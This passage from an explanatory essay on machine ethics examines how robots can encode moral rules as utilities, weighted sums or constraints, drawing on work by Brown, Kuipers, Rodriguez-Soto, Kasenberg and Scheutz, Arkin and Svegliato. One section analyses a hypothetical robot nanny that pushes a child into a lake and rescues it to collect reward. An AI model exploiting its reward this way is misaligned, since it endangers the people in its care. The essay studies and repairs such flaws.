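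A ban on killing one person to prevent five killings is harder to express as a utility. If each killing has a utility of −1, killing one person scores −1 and refusing scores −5, so the robot kills. Raising the penalty does not help, because it multiplies both totals. The usual solution is to let each agent rank outcomes differently. The robot's utility function counts only the killings that the robot itself commits, so killing scores −1 and refusing scores 0. Defenders argue that agents have a special responsibility for their own actions.

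Even that may not be enough if the robot has already started a machine that will kill five people and can stop it only by killing a sixth. The robot would be responsible for the deaths in either case, so the totals are again −1 if it kills the sixth person and −5 if it doesn't, and it kills the sixth person. For the ban to cover this case too, the utility function must count only killings that the robot commits through its present action.

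The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that rights act as trumps, which override considerations of overall benefit. Scheutz applies the idea to robots and says that killing a person is never acceptable, so a robot must not treat it as an option even when every available action is impermissible. Dreier's recipe handles such a rule by giving violations a negative weight with absolute priority over everything else. But absolute priority breaks the continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function can express it. A designer who keeps an ordinary function has to use a large finite penalty instead. If that penalty is a million units, the robot will accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone whenever taking that risk saves more than one unit of energy.

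### Theories that no single ranking can reproduce

Brown argues that some moral theories resist rewriting whatever ranking one chooses. In his model, a moral theory is a rule that takes an agent and a finite set of possible outcomes and returns the outcomes that the agent may choose. He proves that such a rule amounts to maximising one complete ranking of outcomes if and only if it meets three conditions:

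- Agent neutrality: any two agents who face the same set of outcomes may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permissible.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

The ban on killing one to prevent five violates agent neutrality. If the choice is between a world in which robot 1 kills someone and a world in which robot 2 does, each robot must choose the world in which the other kills. Brown considers giving each agent its own ranking, but replies that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. This matters to philosophers arguing about whether consequentialism is true, but much less to a designer, because the expected-utility theorem concerns one agent's preferences, and two robots can have different utility functions.

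Dilemmas are a more serious problem for robots. A theory with absolute prohibitions can forbid every option, as the two bans did in the wounded-person case. A utility function can't do this, because at least one option always has the highest utility. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests ranking the options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is worse than some other. That may save consequentialism, but it doesn't help a robot, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle.

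If the dilemmas are real, a robot that simply takes the highest-scoring option cannot tell from the score whether its action was innocent or merely the least bad wrong available. The score therefore gives it no basis for deciding whether it owes anyone an apology or should report the matter to its supervisor. The designer can add a separate record of violations, but the utility function is then no longer the robot's only representation of morality.

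Brown illustrates dominance with a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the ones with 100 and 120 are right and the one with 80 is wrong. If the option with 120 is replaced by one with 60, the option with 80 becomes right. No fixed ranking fits this theory, because it would have to put the option with 100 above the option with 80 in the first situation and level with it in the second. Robots could easily use a rule like this, for example to accept a good enough plan instead of searching for the best one.

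Philosophers still disagree about which moral theories cannot be rewritten in consequentialist terms. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) claims that even standard rivals of consequentialism, such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics, cannot be. For robots, Brown's examples already show that not every moral requirement can be expressed as a utility. This is possible only for theories that always permit at least one option and compare any two options the same way whatever else is available, and only if each robot may have its own ranking.

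### The robot that pushes a child into a lake

Scheutz suggested that a robot's utility function might have to evaluate sequences of situations that run from the past into the future. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) imagine a robot nanny whose utility function instead evaluates each state separately. The robot gets 0.5 for a rescued child, −0.2 for a child in the water, who might not drown, and 0 for leaving the child alone. If it is confident that it can rescue the child, it pushes the child into a lake and pulls the child out again, because this earns −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and it can earn another 0.3 each time it repeats this.

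To fix this, Yun and colleagues propose giving one score to the whole sequence of states, and they try three formulas. The mean score is the average utility of all the states. The blame score adds up the negative utilities, except that of the starting state, which the robot did not cause, and divides the total by the number of negative states in the whole sequence. The repetition score works like the blame score but also divides each negative utility by the number of times that state has occurred so far. The table also applies these formulas to sequences that begin with a safe child, which Yun and colleagues did not calculate.

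| Sequence | Mean score | Blame score | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the water, rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| In the water, rescued, pushed in, rescued | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| In the water, robot does nothing | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, pushed in, rescued | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Safe, falls in by accident, rescued | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The mean score does not solve the problem, because pushing a safe child in and rescuing it still scores more than leaving it alone. The other two formulas do make pushing worse than leaving the child alone, but neither can give a score above 0. A robot that finds a child in the water therefore scores 0 whether it rescues the child or does nothing, and if the designer subtracts any penalty for the energy a rescue uses, the robot will leave the child in the water. This result depends on how the model treats doing nothing.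 If doing nothing counts as a step that ends with the child still in the water, its blame score falls to −0.1, and a rescue with a small enough energy penalty scores higher.

Despite its name, the blame score also does not depend on who caused the harm. A child who slips and a child whom the robot pushes produce the same sequence of states, and therefore the same score. Because the score is an average, a second, smaller harm can also raise it. Suppose the robot starts from a neutral state and causes a harm worth −0.9, so that its blame score is −0.9. If it then causes a harm worth −0.1, the score rises to −0.5. This sequence is a counterexample to Yun and colleagues' claim that, under this formula, later states cannot make up for a loss. They present their ideas as preliminary, and say that an adequate account would have to include causation, intention and norms.

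This example has a simpler fix that does not require the designer to score sequences. The robot pushes the child because a rescued child is worth more than one who was never in danger. If both are worth 0, pushing and then rescuing the child totals −0.2, while leaving the child alone totals 0. Rescuing a child is still better than leaving it in the water.

The simpler repair fails if the robot can keep two children from falling in by pushing one. It would push, because −0.2 is better than −0.4. This is the problem of killing one to prevent five again, and the solution is similar. The state has to record how the child got into the water, so that "pushed in by this robot" can have a much lower utility than "fell in". Any utility that depends on history can be turned into a utility over states in this way, but the states must then include every part of the past that matters.

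### Kuipers's objections to utility maximisation

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, doubts that maximising utility is a suitable morality for robots. In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) notes that in artificial intelligence, an agent's utility typically means its own expected reward. A utility function could in principle cover everyone's welfare, but he says this is far more difficult and that researchers seldom propose it seriously. When every agent maximises its own reward, they can all end up worse off. His examples include the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Tragedy of the Commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by overgrazing it.

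Robots could easily get into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two delivery robots from different companies share a lift. If both queue, each gains 3. If both push in, they block the door and gain only 1 each. If only one pushes in, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each robot gains 1 more by pushing in, whatever the other does, so both push in and get 1 instead of 3. Kuipers regards moral rules as constraints that prevent this kind of result.

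The best reply is to change what the utility function counts. If each robot maximises the total gain of both, both will queue, because the total is 6 when both queue, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Kuipers says that the purpose of morality is to improve the welfare of everyone in society, so this objection applies only to selfish utilities. Cooperation still depends on trust, as he stresses, because a robot that maximises the total gets nothing when it meets a selfish one.

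He also argues that moral problems often arise suddenly, so robots need rules for responding quickly to familiar patterns, and slower deliberation to revise those rules over time. A defender of utility can accept this. Brown separates the standard that makes an action right from the procedure for choosing it, and a designer could use expected utility to select the rules that the robot then follows without calculating.

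Kuipers's treatment of a well-known thought experiment, however, supports the view that utilities can express moral requirements. A surgeon could kill a healthy man who has come in for a colonoscopy and use his organs to save five patients. Counting only these six lives favours killing him. But if people learned that medical ethics allowed this, many would avoid colonoscopies, and some would die of undetected cancer. Kuipers concludes that even a purely utilitarian analysis would protect the patient once it included these effects.

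That protection depends on the chance that people find out. Suppose the loss of trust would lead to 1,000 deaths. Killing the man saves a net four lives, so a robot surgeon that estimated the chance of discovery at below 0.4% would kill him. To protect the patient even when nobody would find out, the designer has to include the violation itself in the utility function and give it a weight.

### Writing, explaining and computing the utility

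Proving that a utility function exists does not give engineers one they can use. The mechanical recipe for consequentialising helps little, because it ranks outcomes by first determining what the original theory permits. An engineer who could program that step would already have a robot that can identify permissible actions.

The recipe also leaves out information that robots need. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own duty-based theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is imperfect, and a robot designer would have much the same reason to do so. But when outcomes are known, a theory may only rank them, without settling how much worse one is than another. Suppose a robot must never break its promise to be back by three merely to save energy, and no errand uses more than 600 units of energy. If the robot knows what will happen, a penalty of either 601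 or 60,000 for breaking the promise is enough to make it follow this rule. Now suppose a shortcut saves 50 units but carries a 1% chance of making the robot late. The expected loss is about 6 units with a penalty of 601, so the robot takes the shortcut, but 600 units with a penalty of 60,000, so it does not. Somebody has to decide how much risk of breaking a promise is acceptable, because the original rule does not settle this.

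A utility function can also give the right verdict without showing the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an old objection by E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who held that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, rather than wrong because it is bad. Consequentialists dispute this, but the distinction affects what a robot should say to a patient. The patient can understand and challenge the explanation "I promised to be back by three", but not a report that the alternative scored 60,000 units lower, unless the robot can also say which fact the units stand for.

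Computing the function can be harder still. A robot with five possible actions at each of ten steps has 9,765,625 possible sequences of actions, and a utility over histories could give each one a different value. Usually the designer can simplify the function by using patterns in the moral requirement. To represent a promise, the designer adds one fact to the state and one penalty, which can be reused for every promise of that kind. A ban that depends on who caused a death, by which action and at what time involves many more distinctions, and may be easier to write directly as a limit on the robot's actions.

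## What happens when moral values and costs are added into one score?

A designer who has expressed a moral requirement as a utility still has to combine it with the energy, time and damage that an action costs. The simplest method is a weighted sum, a single score made by multiplying each moral value and each cost by a weight and adding the results:

score(action) = sum of (weight × moral value) − sum of (weight × cost)

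The scores of 890, 350 and 798 in the wounded-person case came from a sum of this kind, with weights of 1,000 on the chance of survival and 1 on energy.

### Weights as exchange rates

The weights determine how much of a cost the robot will accept to gain one unit of a moral value. If survival has a weight of 1,000 and energy has a weight of 1, the robot will use up to 1,000 units of energy to turn certain death into certain survival, and up to 10 units to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so only the ratios between them matter.

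Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same method for norms in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*. Obeying an obligation or prohibition adds utility, violating one subtracts it, and every action has a cost. Using a permission can also subtract utility. In one example, an agent plans to build a refugee camp after a disaster, and building it further away than the rules normally allow may lose the agent some trust. The agent obeys whichever norms give the highest total, so it would break a ban on long drives if the camp were worth enough.

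In the wounded-person case, carrying the person adds 0.15 to their chance of survival. If w is the value of a life in units of energy, the robot carries the person when 0.15 × w exceeds the extra energy carrying uses. Under cost assignment 1, the extra energy is 58 units, so w must exceed 58 / 0.15, or about 387. Under cost assignment 2, it is 598 units, so w must exceed 598 / 0.15, or about 3,987.

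| Value of a life in units of energy | Cost assignment 1 | Cost assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 387 | Wait | Wait |
| Between 387 and 3,987 | Carry | Wait |
| Above 3,987 | Carry | Carry |

The value of 1,000 falls in the middle row, so the robot's decision depended on how costs were assigned. An engineer who picked 1,000 as a convenient round number would have unintentionally decided how much cost outweighs a life.

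### A weight large enough to prevail

Some designers will want survival to prevail over energy every time. If the robot has finitely many options, a large enough weight achieves this. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest cost of any option, and let D be the smallest difference in moral value between any two options that are not tied. The moral value always prevails if

w > R / D

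To see why, suppose option A is morally better than option B. A's moral advantage adds at least w × D to its score, which is more than R, while its extra cost is at most R. So A always has the higher score, and cost decides only between options with the same moral value. This is a lexicographic order, a ranking in which each consideration decides only between options that tie on every higher-priority one.

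Under cost assignment 2, R is 598 and D is 0.15, which gives 3,987 again. Holding a tarpaulin over the person while waiting would use 12 units and give a 0.801 chance of survival. If the robot also has this option, D falls to 0.001 and the formula gives 598,000. Comparing the options in pairs shows that any weight above 10,000 is enough, because the tarpaulin uses 10 more units than plain waiting and adds 0.001 to the chance of survival. Adding this one trivial option still raises the required value of a life from about 4,000 units to 10,000.

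A robot that puts a very high weight on human life will also use a lot of energy for very small benefits. At 598,000 units of energy per life, it would use up to 598 units to improve someone's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point.

With infinitely many options, there may be no smallest difference. For example, suppose the robot can carry the person at any speed, and each reduction in speed uses the same extra energy but improves survival by less than the one before. Whatever the weight, the robot will stop slowing down before the chance of survival reaches its maximum. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduces a scoring function for self-driving cars that approaches a lexicographic order in the limit.

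### Computing the weight for a sequence of decisions

A robot that acts repeatedly has too many possible policies to compare by hand. Manel Rodriguez-Soto, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, and colleagues compute a sufficient weight using multi-objective reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. In the multi-objective version, each step produces a separate reward for each objective. If the designer combines these rewards using fixed weights, ordinary single-objective algorithms can solve the problem, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains.

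*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) illustrates the method with the Public Civility Game. Two agents move across a small grid towards their destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks one agent's way. That agent gets 20 for being at its destination and −1 otherwise. It also has two separate ethical rewards, 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and −10 for throwing it at the other agent. Depending on the weight given to the ethical rewards, one of three policies is best.

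| Policy | Task total | Penalty total | Praise total | Ethical weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage away regardless | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The method first finds the policies that are best for at least one set of weights (the convex hull). It then picks the one that does best on the ethical rewards. Finally, it computes the weight above which that policy beats all the others. In the game, 0.59 + 2.4w must exceed 2.27, so w must exceed 0.7. An agent trained in this environment learned to put the garbage in the bin on its way.

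Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if at least one policy is ethical, meaning it does as well as possible on both ethical rewards at once. The reasoning resembles the argument for R / D. Raising the weight eventually makes any unethical policy score worse than the ethical one, so the designer only has to find the policy that needs the largest weight. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) applies the result to a single reward for complying with norms.

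A weight is meaningless without the scale of the reward it multiplies. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) returns to the game with ethical rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, so the agent now needs a weight above 7. But the paper's description of the training run gives the weight as 0.71, apparently a leftover from the earlier version. With that weight on the new scale, throwing the garbage away would score about 4.3 and putting it in the bin about 0.8, so the agent would learn the wrong policy.

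In the 2022 version, an ethical policy must also break no norms, so the guarantee does not cover the pain-medicine case, where every option breaks one.

Robots usually have to respect more than one value. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to several values ranked in order. The ranking includes the agent's own task as the value of "achievement", which may never come first. In their example, a car on a small grid ranks safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. It gets 14 for reaching its destination and −1 otherwise, with separate penalties of 10 for hitting a pedestrian and for driving over a bumpy area. Fourteen policies are on the convex hull, and the ethical one avoids all pedestrians and bumps. An agent trained with the computed weights learned this policy.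 Its achievement total was 6, while a policy that pursues only achievement gets 10.

If the computed weights follow the order in which the paper lists its rewards, they are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. The weights are the smallest that make the ethical policy score highest in this particular environment, so they do not measure importance. At that safety weight, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score by 5.5, and each step of delay lowers it by 1. If roadworks that the designers had not modelled forced the car to either hit a pedestrian or take a detour of six extra steps, hitting the pedestrian would score higher, leaving aside any discounting of later rewards.

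The designers would therefore need to recompute the weights whenever the environment changed, which may take a long time. On test grids with one dimension per objective and seven positions in each dimension, the method took about 6 seconds with four objectives, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly five hours with seven. Finding the convex hull took nearly all of that time.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ethical behaviour in the car example changes with the order of the values. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes using multi-objective learning to design protocols that reflect an organisation's values, and to train its members to respect those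 values when they conflict. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that this approach treats every value as ethical, including achievement, whereas most related work has an agent maximise a non-moral reward within ethical constraints. Calling the task a moral value does not change how the score is calculated.

### The vacuum-cleaning robot

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) attaches weights to norms written as formulas in temporal logic. Its simulated robot vacuums two rooms while a person wanders between them and makes messes. The robot has a limited battery, can take only a limited amount of damage, and has up to four norms.

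| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

At every step, the robot either keeps or suspends each norm. The software represents each formula as an automaton, a set of states and transitions that records how far the robot's history satisfies the formula. When the robot suspends a norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as if that step had not happened, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The violation cost of a course of action is the sum of these costs, with each step counting slightly less than the one before:

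violation cost = sum over steps t of γ^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

Kasenberg and Scheutz set the discount factor γ to 0.99. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost. Apart from discounting, one step in which a person is injured counts as much as 200 steps of damage to the robot, 8,000 steps of interrupting someone or 40,000 steps with a dirty room. Energy has no weight of its own and matters only because a robot with a flat battery can never clean again.

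In the first of four scenarios, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It cannot keep the rooms clean all the time, so it vacuums for as long as it can and suspends the norm while it recharges. The table shows the main choices in the other three scenarios.

| Situation | Option | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot | Wait three steps for it to dry | 2.97 |
| | Vacuum it | 200 |
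| Broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the person | Leave it for even one step | At least 5,001 |
| | Vacuum it and be damaged | 200 |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Warn the person and leave the glass for good | 103.96 |
| | Vacuum it and be damaged | 200 |

The robot chooses the option with the lower expected cost each time. It waits for the puddle to dry and meanwhile cleans up any mess in the other room. When it cannot warn the person about the glass, it vacuums the glass up, because the person has a 0.125 chance of walking in at each step, which gives an expected cost of 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,000 for a single step. When it can warn the person, it interrupts the phone call and then never cleans up the glass. The person has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrives one step later, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving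 the room dirty forever adds 100.

These choices are fairly sensible, but the researchers set the weights themselves and tested them in only four small scenarios. The robot must also know the probability of every transition, and the time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms.

### How discounting limits the cost of a permanent violation

The cost of 100 for leaving the glass on the floor comes from the discount factor. If the robot suspends a norm of weight w for ever, the violation cost is

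w + γw + γ²w + … = w / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this is 100 × w. A dirty room can therefore never cost more than 100, which is half the cost of one step of damage to the robot, so the robot leaves the glass there permanently. If γ were 0.995, the cap would be 200. Warning the person and leaving the glass would then cost 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. In this case, the seemingly technical choice of discount factor determines whether the robot damages itself to clean the floor.

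The cap is also useful because it stops any amount of dirt from outweighing immediate damage to the robot, and any amount of damage from outweighing an immediate injury to a person. The weights for cleaning, damage and injury are 1, 200 and 40,000, so each is 200 times the one before, while a permanent violation counts for only 100 times its weight. For violations that are certain and immediate, these three weights work like a lexicographic order.

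When moral values and costs are added into one score, a robot may accept a small risk of injuring someone, or an injury in the distant future, to avoid damage, even if injury has a much higher cost than damage. If an immediate injury costs 40,000, a 0.4% chance of causing one has an expected cost of 160, so the robot would take that risk to avoid damage costing 200. If future costs are discounted by 1% per step, a certain injury 530 steps later costs about 194, so the robot would let it happen if it could prevent it only by doing 200 worth of damage to itself now.

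Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, and they consider two alternatives. The robot could look only a fixed number of steps ahead, but that would be similarly short-sighted. It could instead minimise the average cost per step over an unlimited future, but then a temporary violation, such as an injury confined to a single step, would add nothing to the average.

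### Do lives and energy have a common unit?

One objection to weighted sums is that lives and energy are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. A designer can choose a weight for a life, but nothing about a life makes 1,000 units more accurate than 5,000.

Defenders of a single score can reply that a robot's choices imply an exchange rate whether or not anyone writes one down. If a robot carries the person when that takes 58 extra units of energy but not when it takes 598, it behaves as if a life were worth between 387 and 3,987 units. People can at least inspect and dispute an explicit weight.

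This reply is sound, but it does not show that a single rate should govern every choice. A hospital might spend whatever it takes on a patient it is already treating and still decline to buy a second ambulance that would save one more life a year. These decisions imply very different rates, and neither is obviously a mistake, but a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot reproduce both.

Fixed rates also allow many small savings to outweigh a life. If a life is weighted at 1,000 units, a plan that saves a fleet of robots 2 units on each of 600 errands saves 1,200 units, so it scores better even if it causes one death. Raising the weight to 10,000 only raises the number of errands needed to more than 5,000.

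*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes keeping the rewards as a list, so that ethical trade-offs stay explicit, and reasoning about the Pareto set instead of a single number. An option is in the Pareto set if no other option is better on at least one count and at least as good on the rest. Choosing from this set would stop the robot from picking an option that is worse than another in every respect, and people could see what they were giving up. But carrying and waiting are both in the set, since carrying is better for the person and waiting uses less energy, so someone still has to choose between them.

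### Small changes in the weights

Under cost assignment 1, the robot waits if a life is worth 386 units and carries the person if it is worth 388. This two-unit difference changes the person's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite a related objection by Peter Vamplew and co-authors that the relative scale of the rewards strongly influences what an agent learns.

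Any rule for choosing between two options has to switch from one to the other somewhere. Near that point the options have almost equal scores, so picking the wrong one loses very little if the weight is about right. Someone who doubts the weight can't assume the loss is small.

Designers can partly solve this problem by working out which range of weights leads to each decision. Under cost assignment 1, everyone who values a life at more than 387 units of energy will agree that the robot should carry the person, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. Under cost assignment 2, a designer who is unsure whether a life is worth 2,000 units or 10,000 needs a more precise estimate, because the decision changes within that range.

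The robot can also represent uncertainty about the weights. MORAL, a method by Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), learns from demonstrations of different social norms and keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed set, though the distribution still has to come from someone's judgements. People can adjust the agent's behaviour interactively, without training a separate policy for each set of preferences. Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in a delivery task and an emergency task, both involving conflicts between norms.

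### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can also miss an option that many people would consider a reasonable compromise. Suppose that, under cost assignment 2, the robot can carry the wounded person part of the way and meet an ambulance. This uses 302 units of energy and gives a 0.86 chance of survival.

| Option | Chance of survival | Energy | Score if a life is worth 3,000 | Score if a life is worth 4,000 | Score if a life is worth 6,000 |
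|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.80 | 2 | 2,398 | 3,198 | 4,798 |
| Meet the ambulance | 0.86 | 302 | 2,278 | 3,138 | 4,858 |
| Carry to hospital | 0.95 | 600 | 2,250 | 3,200 | 5,100 |

Meeting the ambulance never has the highest score. It uses 300 more units of energy than waiting and raises the chance of survival by 0.06, so it scores higher than waiting only if a life is worth more than 5,000 units. Carrying uses another 298 units and raises the chance by a further 0.09, so meeting the ambulance scores higher than carrying only if a life is worth less than about 3,311 units. No value meets both conditions. Yet meeting the ambulance is in the Pareto set, because waiting is worse for the person and carrying uses more energy. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a diagram in which some policies are not the best for any weight. Their guarantee still holds,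 because some weight always selects the policy that does best ethically.

A defender of weighted sums could say that the robot is right to ignore this compromise. If the robot tossed a fair coin to decide between waiting and carrying, the person would have a 0.875 chance of survival and the robot would use 301 units on average. Both figures are better than those for meeting the ambulance, and each patient would have a better chance of survival before the coin landed. The compromise makes sense only if something other than the average matters. For instance, the hospital might forbid the robot to knowingly choose an action with less than a 0.85 chance of survival, or a trip that uses 600 units might leave the battery too low for an emergency.

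The designer can represent the battery problem by making the score non-linear. If every unit of energy above 400 counts double, carrying has a cost of 800, and meeting the ambulance has the highest score when a life is worth between 5,000 and about 5,533 units. But this makes the robot's policy harder to compute. Standard learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that linear sums preserve this equation, which is why researchers use them widely despite their limitations. If energy above 400 units counts double, the cost of the next step depends on how much energy the robot has already used, so the designer has to add a running total to the state.

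## Can moral requirements be limits within which the robot keeps costs low?

A designer who does not want to express the value of a life in units of energy can set a moral constraint, which is a limit that an action or policy must satisfy no matter what resources that takes. Among the options that satisfy the constraint, the robot can save as much energy and time as possible.

### Arkin's ethical governor

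Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied this idea to armed military robots. His ethical governor is software between the controller that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine running within safe bounds. Its constraints are prohibitions and obligations written in logic and taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The governor lets the robot fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Otherwise it blocks the action and reports the reason to the planner and the human operator.

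Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. When the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because attacking cultural sites was prohibited and the cemetery counted as one. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor searched the available combinations of weapon and release position, rejected any that would break a prohibition, and looked among the rest for the one expected to cause the least damage. It chose a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

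So even this governor does some weighing, because it allows more accidental damage when the target is more important. The amounts come from a table that Arkin's group filled in with hypothetical values.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that the design is appealing because engineers can attach a separate unit to an existing machine to constrain its behaviour. DIARC's sets of impermissible actions work similarly. Researchers are still building governors. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a way to enforce social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while a system is running, and reports negligible overhead in simulation and on a real robot. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a governor for robots that handle objects. It represents ethical considerations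 as a risk that varies across the robot's possible decisions, because purely rule-based designs may adapt poorly to uncertain surroundings.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) object in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* that an ethical governor considers only the robot's immediate action. Suppose a hospital robot must never block a fire exit and never enter the operating wing. It reaches a corridor that leads only to a fire exit and the operating wing, and the door will lock behind it. Entering the corridor breaks neither rule, so the governor allows it. Once inside, the robot can only stop in front of the fire exit or go into the wing. The governor can request a new plan at that point, but every available plan breaks a rule.

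The objection matters a great deal for a robot that spends all day moving around a building, but less for the decision Arkin had in mind, because firing a weapon is a single act that nobody can undo.

### Planning within a limit

To avoid such traps, Svegliato and colleagues apply the limit to the whole policy. Their system keeps the task and the ethics in separate modules. An MDP describes the task and contains nothing moral. An "ethical context" holds the morally relevant information, such as a list of forbidden states. A moral principle takes a policy and classifies it as moral or immoral. The robot then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

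maximise the task value of the policy, subject to the policy satisfying the moral principle

They avoid adding penalties to the reward because, as with weighted sums, small changes in the numbers can greatly alter behaviour, and the things being added may have no common unit.

The software solves the problem as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the number of times the robot can expect to perform action a in state s, with later occasions discounted by the factor γ. The program maximises

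sum over s and a of μ(s, a) × expected reward for performing a in s

subject to every μ being zero or more, and to a balance condition for each state s′:

sum over a of μ(s′, a) = probability of starting in s′ + γ × sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) × μ(s, a)

The left side is how often the robot acts in a state, and the right side is how often it starts or arrives there. The designer then adds the moral constraint as another condition on μ.

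The simplest constraint forbids a set of states. If an action has any chance of leading to one of them, its μ must be zero. In the locked corridor, every action leads to a forbidden state, so every μ there is zero. The balance condition then requires the number of arrivals to be zero, so the robot never enters the corridor.

A second constraint sets a tolerance for neglected duties. Each duty has a penalty for neglecting it, and the policy must satisfy

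expected total penalty ≤ tolerance

Svegliato and colleagues base this on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict. A third constraint lets the robot perform an action in a state only if a person chosen as a moral example performed the same action in that state. They associate this constraint with virtue ethics and the forbidden states with divine command theory, but they describe all three as simplified versions that may miss the theories' nuances.

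With a tolerance, the problem becomes a constrained MDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes this as an MDP with several reward functions, where the robot maximises one and the others restrict which policies it may use. In this method, the penalties for different duties go into one total, so moral values are kept separate from energy but duties still trade off against one another. With a penalty of 1 for arriving late, 100 for injuring someone and a tolerance of 3, the robot could use the whole tolerance on three late arrivals or on a 3% chance of an injury. The general form of a constrained MDP, which *MoralityGym* (2026) uses, avoids this trade-off by giving each kind of cost its own upper bound.

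If the constraint is linear, standard techniques find the best policy that satisfies it. Other kinds of constraint give weaker results. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lets the designer write the limit as a formula of deontic logic instead of a number, but its algorithm may stop at a policy that it cannot improve by small changes, even though a better permitted policy exists.

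Svegliato and colleagues also measure what a limit costs. The price of morality is the largest loss of task value, over all states, that results from obeying a moral constraint:

price of morality = max over states of |value of the best moral policy − value of the best unconstrained policy|

In an earlier demonstration, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), a simulated robot crossed a library while avoiding being too loud or too close to people. It took a longer path, and the "price of morality" was 12.7, or 15.2%.

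### The driving simulations and the user study

The main experiment used a simulated car in a city with three kinds of road, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. Each road had light pedestrian traffic with a probability of 0.8 and heavy traffic with a probability of 0.2. The car saw the traffic after turning onto the road, then chose to drive at the limit, 10 miles per hour above it or 10 below it. The reward depended only on time. The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

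| Moral constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also drive below it in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties with a tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
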